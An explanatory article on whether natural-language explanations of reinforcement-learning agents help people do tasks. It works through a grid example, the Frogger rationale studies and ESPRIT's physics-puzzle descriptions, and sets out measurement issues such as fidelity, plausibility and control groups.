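# Natural-language explanations of reinforcement-learning agents, and whether they help people solve the task

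## What an agent's explanation is and how its benefit is measured

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, gains points for good outcomes and loses them for bad ones, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more points. Agents trained this way have learned to play Atari games and Go and to control robots. A trained agent is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers used to compute an action from a description of the situation. A person can watch such an agent play very well and have no idea why it chose its actions.

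Since about 2017, researchers have built systems that describe an agent's behaviour in ordinary sentences. This work is part of explainable reinforcement learning, a field that also produces heat maps, video clips and decision trees. One hope is that people who read why a good player moved as it did might play better themselves. Whether the sentences improve people's play is a separate question from whether readers like them or whether they are true.

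### A key, a door and a pit

In a hypothetical task, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid five squares wide and four high, and has to reach an exit in the bottom right corner. A wall fills the fourth column except for a locked door in the second row from the bottom. The key is in the top left corner. Diagonally below the key, in the second column, is a pit that ends the run.

The state is all the information the agent has at a given moment: which square it is on, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. An action is one thing it can do, such as moving a square, picking up the key or unlocking the door. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number the designer has chosen. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step and 20 for entering the pit, and gains 20 for reaching the exit and 8 for picking up the key. The designer added the 8 points as a training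 aid, so that the agent would receive a positive reward before it first found the exit.

A policy is the rule, learned or written, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run. The trained agent's run takes twelve steps:

| Steps | Actions | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Up, up, up | −3 |
| 4 | Pick up the key | +7 |
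| 5–8 | Right, right, down, down | −4 |
| 9 | Unlock the door | −1 |
| 10–12 | Right, right, down to the exit | +17 |

The total is 16, the most this grid allows. To find such a run, a common algorithm called Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. It stands for the total reward to expect from taking that action and acting well from then on. After each step the algorithm corrects the estimate, by a rule that Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

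Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. With no discounting (γ = 1), the final estimates for the starting square are 16 for going up and 14 for going right, because a step to the right wastes two moves, so the agent goes up. Neither number contains any information about a key or a door, so a written explanation has to supply it.

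*ESPRIT* (Rajani, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which presents a system for describing solutions to simulated physics puzzles, defines an event as pivotal if it results from the action taken and the goal can't be reached without it. Leaving aside the moves between squares, two events in the grid run are pivotal: picking up the key on step 4 and unlocking the door on step 9.

### True, useful, or both

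One possible explanation of the run is that on every step the agent took the action with the highest estimated total reward. This is true, but it is also true of any other agent that works this way, in any game, so a person about to try the grid learns nothing from it.

An explanation might read: "The agent noticed that the door was locked, so it went for the key first. With the door open, it would have walked straight to the exit." This is good advice for a person who only needs to reach the exit in as few steps as possible, but it is false of the agent. Even if the door were open from the start, the agent would fetch the key, because that route would earn 17 points in 11 steps, thanks to the designer's bonus, while walking straight to the exit would earn 14 points in 6 steps.

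A plainer explanation is better: "The agent picked up the key on step 4 and used it to open the door on step 9. Every route to the exit requires both." This is true of the run, and a newcomer can learn from it what to do. It includes no claim about the agent's motive.

The locked-door story is a rationale, a plain-language reason that fits the situation but need not report the computation behind the action. The idea comes from Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*. A rationale may be true, but a reader can't tell whether it is. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that plausible but invalid reasons may raise people's trust in an agent without giving them grounds for it.

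An explanation's fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately it describes what the agent did and what determined it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give an extreme hypothetical example of explanations that are useful but not faithful. A program answers questions and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. When its answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible highlights and reject the others. They would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the program reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that good user performance is no evidence of fidelity.

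An explanation can also be true of the agent and still mislead a person doing the task. "The agent always fetches the key, because the key is worth 8 points" is true of the grid agent, but a person who copied that habit when the door was already open would waste five steps.

Explanations written by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can also contain hallucinations, which are statements that the model's input or the facts do not support. An example is a description of the agent jumping over the pit when it never jumped. Checking the text against the trajectory will reveal this error, but not the problem with the locked-door story, in which every visible event is correct. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) draws a similar distinction for language models themselves, between output that departs from the input and output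 that misstates the model's own reasoning.

### One action, one run or a whole policy

Explanations differ in how much of the agent's behavior they cover. An answer to "Why did it go up on step 1?" covers a single action, and the account of the key on step 4 and the door on step 9 covers one run. A summary of the whole policy might read, "It fetches the key wherever the key is, then goes to the door, and never steps into the pit." Researchers often call an explanation of a single decision local and an explanation of the whole policy global.

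A reason for one action may help someone who is stuck on that very square. The story of a run gives the order in which things have to happen, but not what the agent would do if the key were somewhere else. A policy summary covers new layouts but leaves out exceptions. In his survey, Saulières found 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences of actions. He suspects this reflects the influence of earlier research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, where researchers can explain a single decision or the whole model but there is no sequence of actions to explain.

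### What a study can measure

Saulières found a user study in only 55 of 238 papers in the field. When researchers do recruit people, opinions are the easiest thing to collect. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and they offer a questionnaire with items such as whether the explanation has enough detail and seems complete. They also hypothesize that satisfying explanations give people a better mental picture of the system, which leads to suitable trust and better performance. But a reader might well rate the locked-door story above the plainer account because it includes a motive, and end up with the wrong picture of the agent.

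More trust in a system is not always better. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that people who trust a system too much overlook its errors, while those who trust it too little ignore its correct advice.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object to studies that rely only on users' ratings of explanations. They argue that ratings record what users think and may vary with the wording of a question and who answers it. Researchers nevertheless call an explanation successful because people rated it well, without testing it for its intended purpose. Gyevnar and Towers want studies to also measure what they call actionability, an explanation's ability to change what people do. They would keep the ratings, partly because comparing the two can reveal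 users who are confident but wrong.

This seems right, but actionability covers any change in behaviour, including a change for the worse. The sentence about the key's 8 points would count as actionable. User benefit is narrower and means an improvement in the person's own performance at the task.

Gyevnar and Towers sort their measures by whether the explanation is for debugging or teaming. In debugging, a developer checks an agent before release or investigates a failure afterwards, and the tests mostly measure whether the developer can predict what the agent will do. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) have since proposed, in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, scoring explanations by how well a repaired agent performs. In teaming, people and agents work on a task together during use, and the tests measure their score and how often they get in each other's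 way. Reading hints while playing the grid counts as teaming, but reading them beforehand and then playing alone without them fits neither category. The second case may matter most for a person who hopes to learn.

**Fidelity.** Measuring fidelity requires experiments on the agent, because a person who could judge it by reading would not need the explanation. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) describe the usual approach, which is to disturb the steps or features that the explanation identifies as critical and measure how far the agent's score falls. If the key is blocked on step 4, the grid agent never reaches the exit, but if the agent is made to stand still for one step on the way to the door, it loses only one point. This supports the claim that the key mattered, but testing the locked-door explanation would require opening the door and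 watching what the agent does. Different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

In a prediction test, people read an explanation and then state what the agent will do next, or what it would do in a new state. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call this forward simulation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They also describe counterfactual simulation, in which people identify what would have to change for the output to change. Questions about the next action can be too easy. Anyone would guess "up" when the agent is on the square below the key, and an explanation that names the action reveals the answer.

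In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward rule (one agent earned the most by losing a life quickly), and had people pick the right goal from a list of four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also recorded people's confidence in each answer and timed them with a hidden clock.

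Good predictions suggest that an explanation is both accurate and clear enough, so *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats prediction tests as evidence of both. When predictions are bad, the test doesn't show which of the two was missing. People who predict an agent well also may not do the task well themselves. A reader who knows about the 8-point bonus will predict the grid agent perfectly and may still take the long way round. Buçinca and colleagues worry that a prediction test forces people to pay attention to the machine and its explanation, whereas people with a task of their own can ignore both.

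**Assisted performance** is how well a person does the task while the explanation or advice is available. It is the natural measure for a tool that people will always have, but a high score may come from copying. **Unassisted performance** is how well the person does after the help is removed, which shows learning. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) measured both. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of some nutrient, and each underlying fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, came up in three different questions. They answered the first before any help, the second with help, and the third afterwards to test what they had learned. A version for the grid would need a new layout each time, because otherwise people could pass the last test by remembering "up, up, up".

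Almost any study can record how long people take. Gyevnar and Towers list time as a measure for both debugging and teaming, but call it very noisy. A slow answer may come from a confusing text or from careful thought, and a fast one may mean that the person understood or that they stopped reading.

### Why a study needs two control groups

Suppose that people play new grids with a text on the screen that recommends each move and gives a reason for it, and that they do better than people who play alone. The reason may have had nothing to do with it, because the text also told them where to go. To find out, a study needs a group that sees an action-only hint, meaning the recommended move with no reason attached. Invented scores, as the percentage of grids solved, show the arithmetic:

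| Group | Before | With help | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help (plays alone throughout) | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| Action-only hint | 50 | 72 | 55 |
| Same hint plus a reason | 50 | 76 | 65 |

While the help is on the screen, people who read reasons score 24 points higher than those who play alone. The recommended move accounts for 20 of those points (72 − 52) and the text for 4 (76 − 72). After the help is removed, the action-only group shows no gain beyond what everyone got from practice, while the text adds 10 points (65 − 55). Comparing the readers only with their own earlier score would show a gain of 15 points, but 5 of those come from practice.

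The action-only group is needed because, without it, all 24 points would appear to come from the explanation. The group without help is needed to tell whether the system is worth having. Without that group, the 4-point gain from the text would still be visible, but people playing alone might have scored 80, which would mean that both kinds of help did harm. Buçinca and colleagues used these three groups in their decision-making experiment, and *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) calls for the same two comparisons.

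Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a "No Explanation" group in any study, and add that in some cases this group could see a plain description of the agent's next action. Despite its name, that would be an action-only group, and a study with no other control would still have no participants who play without help.

Even with both controls, the 4 points measure what a reason adds to a recommended move. A reason shown without the move might have a larger or smaller effect, and measuring it would require another group. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest another comparison well worth making, with explanations written by people. If a good human teacher's explanations add only 5 points on these grids, a program that adds 4 is doing well.

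## Frogger: learning to give reasons from human commentary

In the arcade game Frogger, the player moves a frog up the screen, first across lanes of traffic and then over a river on floating logs. Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and their colleagues used the game from 2017 to 2019 in early experiments on giving reasons for an agent's moves. Ehsan and Riedl (2020) recall in *Human-centered Explainable AI* that RL agents had no trouble with the game. The researchers chose it because anyone can learn it and judge whether a move makes sense, whereas how an RL agent learns is hard for outsiders to follow.

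### Translating moves into sentences

Ehsan and colleagues treated explanation as a translation problem. A program can learn to translate French into English from many pairs of matching sentences, and theirs would learn from pairs of game situations and remarks about them. Nobody had collected such pairs, so in 2017 the group asked 12 people to play Frogger while thinking aloud. The players uploaded their recordings to a transcription service and assigned their remarks to particular moves, which produced 225 pairs.

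The researchers used these remarks to write a grammar, a set of rules for generating similar sentences. Each sentence depended on the board before the move, the move itself and the board afterwards, so the grammar could produce a comment for any move in the game. It also provided an answer key, since the researchers knew which rule applied in each situation. The training data were therefore semi-synthetic, consisting of rule-generated sentences modelled on people's remarks.

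The translator was an encoder-decoder network, made up of two linked neural networks. The researchers wrote out the board as a string of symbols, such as one for a car and another for a log. The encoder reads this string in order and condenses it into a list of numbers, which the decoder turns into a sentence, one word at a time. An attention mechanism lets the decoder give some parts of the board more weight than others as it picks each word. During training, the algorithm adjusts both networks to bring their output closer to the sentence paired with each situation. The translator had to learn English from the Frogger sentences, whereas later systems used language models that could already write it.

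The researchers tested the network on a fifth of the examples, which they had held back from training. They counted a generated sentence as correct if the grammar sentence it most resembled came from the right rule. The network was right 78% of the time on a map with 25% obstacles, 69% at 50% obstacles and 80% at 75%. Always choosing the map's most common rule would have been right 17% to 20% of the time. These are good results, but they measure only how well the sentences fit the situations. The answer key came from the grammar, so even a perfect score would not be evidence of how the agent chose its moves.

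### Three robots with different captions

In the same paper, 53 adults recruited online imagined they were trapped in a protective dome while robots fetched their food across a redrawn Frogger board. They watched six videos, three of successes and three of failures. The three robots moved identically and differed only in their captions. One robot's captions gave reasons written by the network, another's stated the move ("I will move right"), and the third's showed the numerical values the agent assigned to its actions.

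The participants then ranked the robots by how satisfying their captions were. The robot that gave reasons received the most first-place rankings and did significantly better than both others. The robot that made plain statements ranked above the one that gave numbers. People liked learning why the robot moved, and many also liked its personality. One wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another could not wait for its next remark. Some preferred the robot that made plain statements because they found the one that gave reasons too talkative.

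Comparing the reasons with plain statements shows what the reasons added to people's satisfaction. But the reasons were also chattier, and the ranking doesn't show how much of the added satisfaction came from their information and how much from their charm.

A later study with the same three kinds of caption suggests that how friendly the robot seemed mattered a good deal. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 83 people with no background in AI. Both groups ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, confidence in the robot, and willingness to give it a second chance after a failure. The students preferred reasons to plain statements on all five measures, while the laypeople showed a significant preference for reasons only on friendliness. This does not prove that the two kinds of caption were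 equal on the other four, but the group had designed rationales for laypeople, so the lack of a clearer result on understandability is disappointing.

The students ranked the robot that displayed the numbers as more intelligent than the one with plain statements, even though nobody had told the participants what the numbers meant or which action each one belonged to. Some laypeople thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand it. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) uses this as an example of an explanation that creates misplaced trust even though its designers didn't intend to deceive anyone.

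### Two thousand remarks and two views of the board

In *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues replaced the grammar because writing one takes a lot of work. Their version of Frogger paused for ten seconds after every move and switched on the player's microphone. A speech-recognition program transcribed the remark, and the player could correct it immediately or in a replay at the end. Sixty players supplied over 2,000 remarks, each already attached to a move. The network now learned directly from these remarks instead of from generated sentences.

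In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) used the players' remarks to produce two styles of rationale. They did this by changing how much of the board the network received, rather than by asking players for different kinds of comment. In the focused-view version, the network received a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, which was also as much as an RL agent needed to play well. In the complete-view version, it received the whole board, but the researchers replaced about a fifth of the squares with dummy values to stop it from relying on coincidences in the training data.

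The two versions produced noticeably different sentences. In the focused-view rationale for one move to the right, the frog had to avoid cars to its left and in front. The complete-view rationale was "I moved right to be more centered", with the added reason that this left more time to react to a car from either side. The longer sentences were also sometimes garbled. One contained "if the law goes to the right of the screen", presumably because the speech-recognition program misheard a player's "log".

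### What viewers rated and preferred

In the first of two studies, 128 people watched five videos, each showing a single move accompanied by three rationales. The network generated one, in the focused-view style for half of the participants and the complete-view style for the others. The second was a player's remark that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move, and the third was a remark picked at random from the whole collection. Participants rated each rationale on a five-point scale for four statements: that it made them confident in the character's ability, looked human-made, justified the action adequately, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

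The network's sentences scored significantly higher than the random remarks on all four measures, and lower overall than the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that random remarks are a weak baseline. Players made those remarks, but usually about other moments, so beating them mainly shows that the network's sentences suited the move on the screen. Complete-view rationales received higher ratings than focused-view ones, but different people rated the two styles, and the researchers warned in their workshop paper against drawing firm conclusions from the comparison.

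In their written comments, people praised rationales that described the scene correctly, were clear, and showed an understanding of the rules and planning ahead. They noticed errors they could check against the video. One participant had very little confidence in sentences that mentioned an object that wasn't there. Others judged a rationale by whether they would have given the same reason themselves.

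The moves in these videos came from human players, not an RL agent, and the researchers fed those moves into the network to generate the rationales. So when participants agreed that a rationale helped them understand the agent, they were rating an explanation of a human player's move.

The second study compared the two styles directly. Another 65 people saw both for the same moves and chose between them. Roughly three quarters preferred the complete view on every question:

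| Question | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected but not wrong? | 18 | 45 |

People said that the complete-view rationales showed planning, while the focused ones dealt only with the next step. Many also wanted the detail for practical reasons. One expected to "catch mistakes earlier before it makes them", and another wanted to find and fix the faulty step in the robot's reasoning. A minority thought short rationales would make a mistake easier to trace.

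### Human reasons for a machine's move

Every version of the system bases its sentences on what people say when they make similar moves. Ehsan and colleagues deliberately give the network only the board and the move, not the Q-values or anything else from the calculation that selected the move. They use "explanation" for accounts in any form, including those that expose a system's inner workings, and "rationale" for plain-language accounts that do not. In 2017 they called the technique "rationalization", but they later dropped the word, partly because it suggests making excuses.

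People do not always know why they did something, and when pressed they make up a plausible reason. Others accept such reasons and feel that they have learned something about the speaker. Ehsan and colleagues proposed that a machine's rationales could work in the same way. They expected laypeople to find rationales easier to follow than statements about Q-values. They also expected people to feel more rapport with such a system and be more willing to use it. The network could produce rationales quickly enough for people working alongside an agent, and for any agent whose states and actions researchers could write out as symbols. The group accepted that a rationale might need a technical explanation beside it where accuracy mattered more.

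The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because a listener who hears a person guess at their own motives can fill in a lot from being human too, while an RL agent may have learned to play in a quite different way. The 2017 paper gives this possible difference as a reason for choosing Frogger. The network also cannot distinguish between two agents that make the same move for different reasons. In the grid with the key and the locked door, agents trained with and without the 8-point bonus would both fetch the key, and a network trained on human remarks would presumably explain both moves by the need to open the door.

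In 2019 Ehsan and colleagues nevertheless wrote that rationales provide insight into why an agent made a decision, but none of their experiments tested this. In his survey, Saulières groups the Frogger papers with methods that explain an action by the features that mattered and the outcomes expected. That grouping fits the content of the sentences, but it doesn't establish whether those features mattered to the agent.

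Milani and colleagues cite the Frogger work as their example when they warn about plausible but invalid reasons. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already described how user studies could favor such reasons. She distinguishes descriptive explanations, which follow the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. People tend to trust what matches their expectations, so an explanation may score well in a study based on their judgments because it agrees with a mistaken belief, and researchers then imitate the methods that scored best.

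The Frogger results partly support this worry. A viewer who asks "would I have given that reason?" will give a low rating to a true account of an agent that does not play like a person. The preference for the complete view is more troubling because, as Ehsan and Riedl point out, complete-view sentences can draw on parts of the board that the agent's algorithm does not consider. An agent that receives only the squares near the frog cannot have moved because of a log at the far end of the river. Yet people preferred this style for catching mistakes and repairing the agent's reasoning, both of which require an accurate account. By 2020 Ehsan and Riedl were asking whether explanations should always encourage people to accept a system's decisions, and suggested that some should invite doubt instead.

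### Nobody measured the viewers' own play

None of these studies measured whether the rationales improved anyone's play. The two groups of players who supplied the remarks, one of 12 and one of 60, did so before any network had been trained to help them. The people who judged the results watched videos but were not asked to play Frogger or predict the agent's next move.

The ratings measure what *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls plausibility, which is how convincing an account is, whether or not it is faithful. They do not show whether a reader could predict the agent's moves or would get more frogs across the river. It is quite possible that the explanations would improve a reader's play even if they are false of the agent, because they derive from the remarks of people playing the game. Staying near the center to gain time is a sensible tip for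 a beginner, whatever made the agent move there. Testing for such an improvement would not have been difficult, because the 2017 study already had a robot that stated its moves without reasons. The researchers needed only to add a group without captions and have everyone play before and after the videos.

High ratings could not safely have replaced such a test. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an RL agent and saw one of three kinds of explanation of how its behavior had changed. Average satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups. People who saw the board on which they had given feedback were the most likely to agree that the explanations showed them the effect of their feedback. But the final agents scored highest in another group, whose members were also the most willing to let the trained agent act for them. In *Leveraging Rationales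 to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) noted that the Frogger studies had mainly measured perceived understanding, and they measured how well people played chess when given rationales.

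## Physics puzzles: describing the events that lead to a solution

ESPRIT, a system built by Rajani and colleagues at Salesforce Research and Yale University, describes the important events in a solved physics puzzle. Its descriptions were meant to let a user solve the puzzle "more efficiently and reliably". They describe what happened in a simulation but not why a person or program chose the solution, so they don't explain an RL agent's decisions.

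### One ball and several hundred frames

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) introduced the puzzles to test whether programs can reason about physics. Each puzzle is a two-dimensional scene of balls, bars and jars. Black objects stay fixed, and the rest fall, roll and collide. In the version ESPRIT uses, the player adds one red ball, choosing its position and size, and can't intervene once the simulation starts. The player wins if two specified objects, such as a green ball and a blue one, touch for at least three seconds. Otherwise, the scene resets and the player tries again.

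Each of the 25 puzzle templates has 100 versions, which differ in the positions or sizes of the objects. The physics contains no randomness, so the same red ball in the same place always produces the same result. Bakhtin and colleagues give players higher scores for solving puzzles in fewer attempts. They designed the one-ball puzzles so that placing balls at random would solve them in no more than 10,000 attempts on average.

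A PHYRE run contains one decision, followed by an average of 658 frames of physics, whereas the agent in the grid with the key and the door made a decision at every step. An explanation of a PHYRE run therefore has to describe a chain of consequences, most of which the player can't see in the opening scene.

Rajani and colleagues found successful simulations for 2,441 of the 2,500 one-ball puzzles. They left out the other 59, which seemed more complex and might have taken too many trials. ESPRIT describes each solution from the record of the successful run, which doesn't show how anyone found the right position for the ball. The text would be the same whether that position came from an RL agent, a person or a lucky guess. Rajani and colleagues suggest that RL agents might one day learn faster by using such descriptions, but they did not train an agent.

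This makes the text easier to check than a Frogger rationale. Readers can compare a sentence such as "the green ball rolls to the right" with the recorded run to see whether it is true, without having to find out what an agent was computing.

### From 54 collisions to seven

ESPRIT records only collisions, because gravity and friction matter in these puzzles as causes or effects of objects meeting. It also counts two objects separating as a collision, for example when a ball rolls off a raised bar. An average run has 54 of these events, many of them unimportant, such as the small bounces of a ball that has already landed.

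The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pivotal events, those that the red ball caused and that were needed to reach the goal. The workers marked about seven events per puzzle. In a second round, people watched an animation of the run, saw pictures of the pivotal collisions, and described the opening scene and the events in their own words.

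To select the events in a new run automatically, Rajani and colleagues trained a classifier, a small neural network that estimates the probability that a collision is pivotal. Its 13 inputs are the time step and, for each of the two objects, the shape, horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, and angle of rotation. The system keeps the collision if the estimate is above 50%.

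The classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.90, and a simpler decision tree scored 0.87. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of selected events that were right) with recall (the share of right events that were selected). These results are probably less impressive than they look, though Rajani and colleagues call them strong. Only 893 of the 6,893 test collisions were pivotal. A baseline in the paper labels every collision pivotal, so its recall should be 1, but the paper reports 0.11. The most likely reason is that the published scores are averages over pivotal and non-pivotal collisions, weighted by how common each kind is. A program that labeled no collisions pivotal would then have an F1 score of about 0.81.

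The 13 numbers also leave out the goal and the objects' colors, which show which two objects have to touch. An event is pivotal only in relation to a goal, so the network must have relied on regularities, such as when and where the important collisions usually happen. In the decision tree, the time step was the most informative of the 13 inputs. A classifier can do well with such regularities because the researchers split the puzzles randomly between training and testing, so most test puzzles were new layouts of templates that appeared dozens of times in training. Bakhtin and colleagues had also provided a harder split, in which all the test templates are new, but ESPRIT's results do not cover it.

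The labels record which collisions people judged to be necessary after looking at pictures. The researchers could have tested whether a collision was necessary more directly, by using the simulator to let the two objects pass through each other and checking whether the run still reached the goal. People's judgments may well be good, but a classifier trained on them learns any mistakes they contain.

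### Writing the description

The researchers tried two ways of turning the events into sentences. One was a table-to-text model, a neural network that converts rows of data into prose. Other researchers had originally trained it to summarize basketball games. For each puzzle, the model takes a list of records as input. Each record contains one fact about one object, such as the green ball's shape (a circle) or its horizontal position (76).

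A description of a game or a puzzle has to keep track of who did what. The model therefore has an entity memory, a separate list of numbers for each object. The list starts from the average of the object's records, and the model can revise it with every word it writes:

u(t) = (1 − δ) · u(t − 1) + δ · ũ(t)

Here u(t) is the object's list after word t, and ũ(t) is a proposed replacement, which the model computes from what it has written so far. When δ is 0, the model keeps the old numbers, when δ is 1, it uses the new ones, and for values in between, it mixes the two. To choose the next word, the model first weights each object and then each record about that object. This lets it write several words about the red ball before it moves on to the green one.

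Rajani and colleagues tested two versions. The averaging version starts generating text from an average of all the records. The sequence version first processes the records forwards and backwards, so that the order of events can influence the text.

The alternative was GPT, an early language model from 2018, which the researchers trained further on the human descriptions. Its input was a description of the opening scene followed by the words "The red ball is placed and", which it had to continue. It received no table or list of the pivotal events, so it could only guess what had happened. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that this made the comparison unfair, so GPT's results are weak evidence of how well a language model would do with the same data.

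In one published example, a person wrote that the red ball lands on the ground, and that the green ball lands on top of it and rolls to the right over a black vertical bar. The averaging version produced a similar but longer description, in which the green ball rolls right "towards the purple goal". In the sequence version's description, the red ball knocks the green ball "to the left", and the green ball then "rolls leftwards" and lands on the purple floor.

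That hallucination could mislead somebody trying to solve the puzzle into putting the red ball on the wrong side. Both versions occasionally made this kind of mistake. Rajani and colleagues conclude that the table-to-text approach is not adequate for learning the direction of motion. A simple check against the green ball's horizontal positions before and after the collision, which the simulator provides, could have caught many of these errors.

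### Choosing among four ball positions

To test the descriptions, the researchers showed people a text and four pictures of the same puzzle, each with the red ball in a different place. People had to choose the only position that led to the goal, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Three people judged each case, and the researchers used the majority answer.

The raw scores include lucky guesses. If readers can identify the right picture from the text for some share of the puzzles and guess at random on the rest, they will get about a quarter of the rest right. The share they identified is then the score minus 25, divided by 75, which is the difference between chance and a perfect score. For the sequence version, this gives (40.2 − 25) / 75, or about 20%.

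| Source of the text | Correct choices | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 26.8% | 2.4% |
| Table-to-text, averaging version | 36.6% | 15.5% |
| Table-to-text, sequence version | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| Human description | 44.7% | 26.3% |

The best program's descriptions led readers to the right picture about three quarters as often as human descriptions did, but even the human descriptions succeeded in only about a quarter of the puzzles. The test set had 246 puzzles, so the gap between the sequence version and the human descriptions is 11 puzzles, which could easily be due to chance.

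These are also the majority answers of three readers, which tend to be more accurate than one reader's answers, and a person using ESPRIT would normally read alone. If the three readers judged independently, spread their wrong answers evenly and had any ties broken at random, a group score of 40.2% would correspond to about 37% for a single reader. After correction for guessing, the group score would be 20% and the single reader's 15%.

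Rajani and colleagues attribute the poor result for human descriptions to reporting bias, the tendency to leave out what seems obvious. For instance, people did not always mention whether a ball rolled left or right. This is plausible, but readers also had to imagine how each of the four red balls would fall and compare the result with the text. Two positions might differ by a distance too small to mention in an ordinary description. Readers did better when they only had to match a description of an opening scene to one of four scenes from different puzzles. They were right 70.2% of the time with human descriptions, 58.1% with the sequence version, and again no more often than chance with GPT's descriptions.

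Automatic scores did not match how well the explanations helped readers. Researchers often judge generated text by how many words it shares with a text written by a person. On BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, GPT's accounts of the events scored highest, at 24.3, although they were useless to readers. The averaging version scored 20.5 and the sequence version 20.4. GPT did much worse on measures that count matching pairs of words or give credit for related words. But even these put the averaging version slightly ahead of the sequence version, although readers did better with the sequence version. Salesforce's *Explaining Solutions to Physical Reasoning Tasks*, a summary of the project for general readers, says that such scores failed to capture whether the physics was correct or the events came in a natural order.

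The researchers also had people look for words in the descriptions that implied gravity, friction or collision, such as "rolls" for friction and "hit" for collision. Both table-to-text versions scored higher than human descriptions on all three. The difference was largest for friction, where the sequence version scored 70.7 and human descriptions 43.0. This shows that the programs spelled out physical details that people took for granted, but the scores don't measure whether those details were right, since "rolls leftwards" would earn the same credit as "rolls to the right".

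### Whether the text would help someone solve a puzzle

The matching test measures more than satisfaction, because people had to use the text and could answer incorrectly. But it is still far from the stated goal, because readers were given a description of the puzzle's solution and only had to recognize that solution among four pictures. Someone playing PHYRE has to come up with the solution, choosing from more than 2.5 million combinations of position and size.

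No group chose among the four pictures without a text. Such a group might have beaten the 25% expected from random guessing by using common sense about how balls fall. The closest substitute is the group that read GPT's text, and its score of 26.8% suggests that common sense alone helped little. But GPT's text was repetitive and ungrammatical, and may have confused people who would have done better without it.

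The researchers did not time anyone, so they did not test the "more efficiently" claim. Nor did anyone place a ball or attempt a new puzzle after reading. For a puzzle like this, the new attempt is the most important test, because an action-only hint in PHYRE would show where to put the red ball, and since the physics never varies, copying it would solve the original puzzle at once. Text could not improve on that, but it might teach a method that still works when the copied position fails. A reader who understood that the red ball must land first and act as a ramp for the green one could try the same thing with the wall in a different place. PHYRE is well suited to testing this because every template comes in 100 versions.

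Parés-Morlans, Yi and colleagues (2025) show in *Causal-PIK* that people's performance on these puzzles is easy to measure. They mainly study a program that solves physics puzzles, but for comparison they had 50 people play online, without any text explaining solutions. After some time in a practice area and one easy puzzle, each person attempted one version of each of the 25 one-ball templates, with up to ten tries per puzzle. They spent an average of 1.7 minutes on a puzzle.

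The players' average score was 36.6, where solving every puzzle on the first try would earn 100 and needing all ten tries every time would earn 4. This left plenty of room for an explanation to help. A study of ESPRIT could have used the same game. One group would read a description of one solved version before playing another, a second would get no help, and a third would watch the animation of the solution without any text, since the animation alone might teach the trick just as well.

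### Pool shots as lists of events

More recent systems also turn simulations into lists of events, but mainly so that a language model can use them. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), for example, a language model receives a PHYRE-style puzzle and a simulator that can report which objects touched. *CueTip* (Memery, Denamganai and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant for a simplified game of pool in which each player has to pocket three colored balls. The user types a request, such as for a defensive shot, and the assistant recommends a shot with a short explanation.

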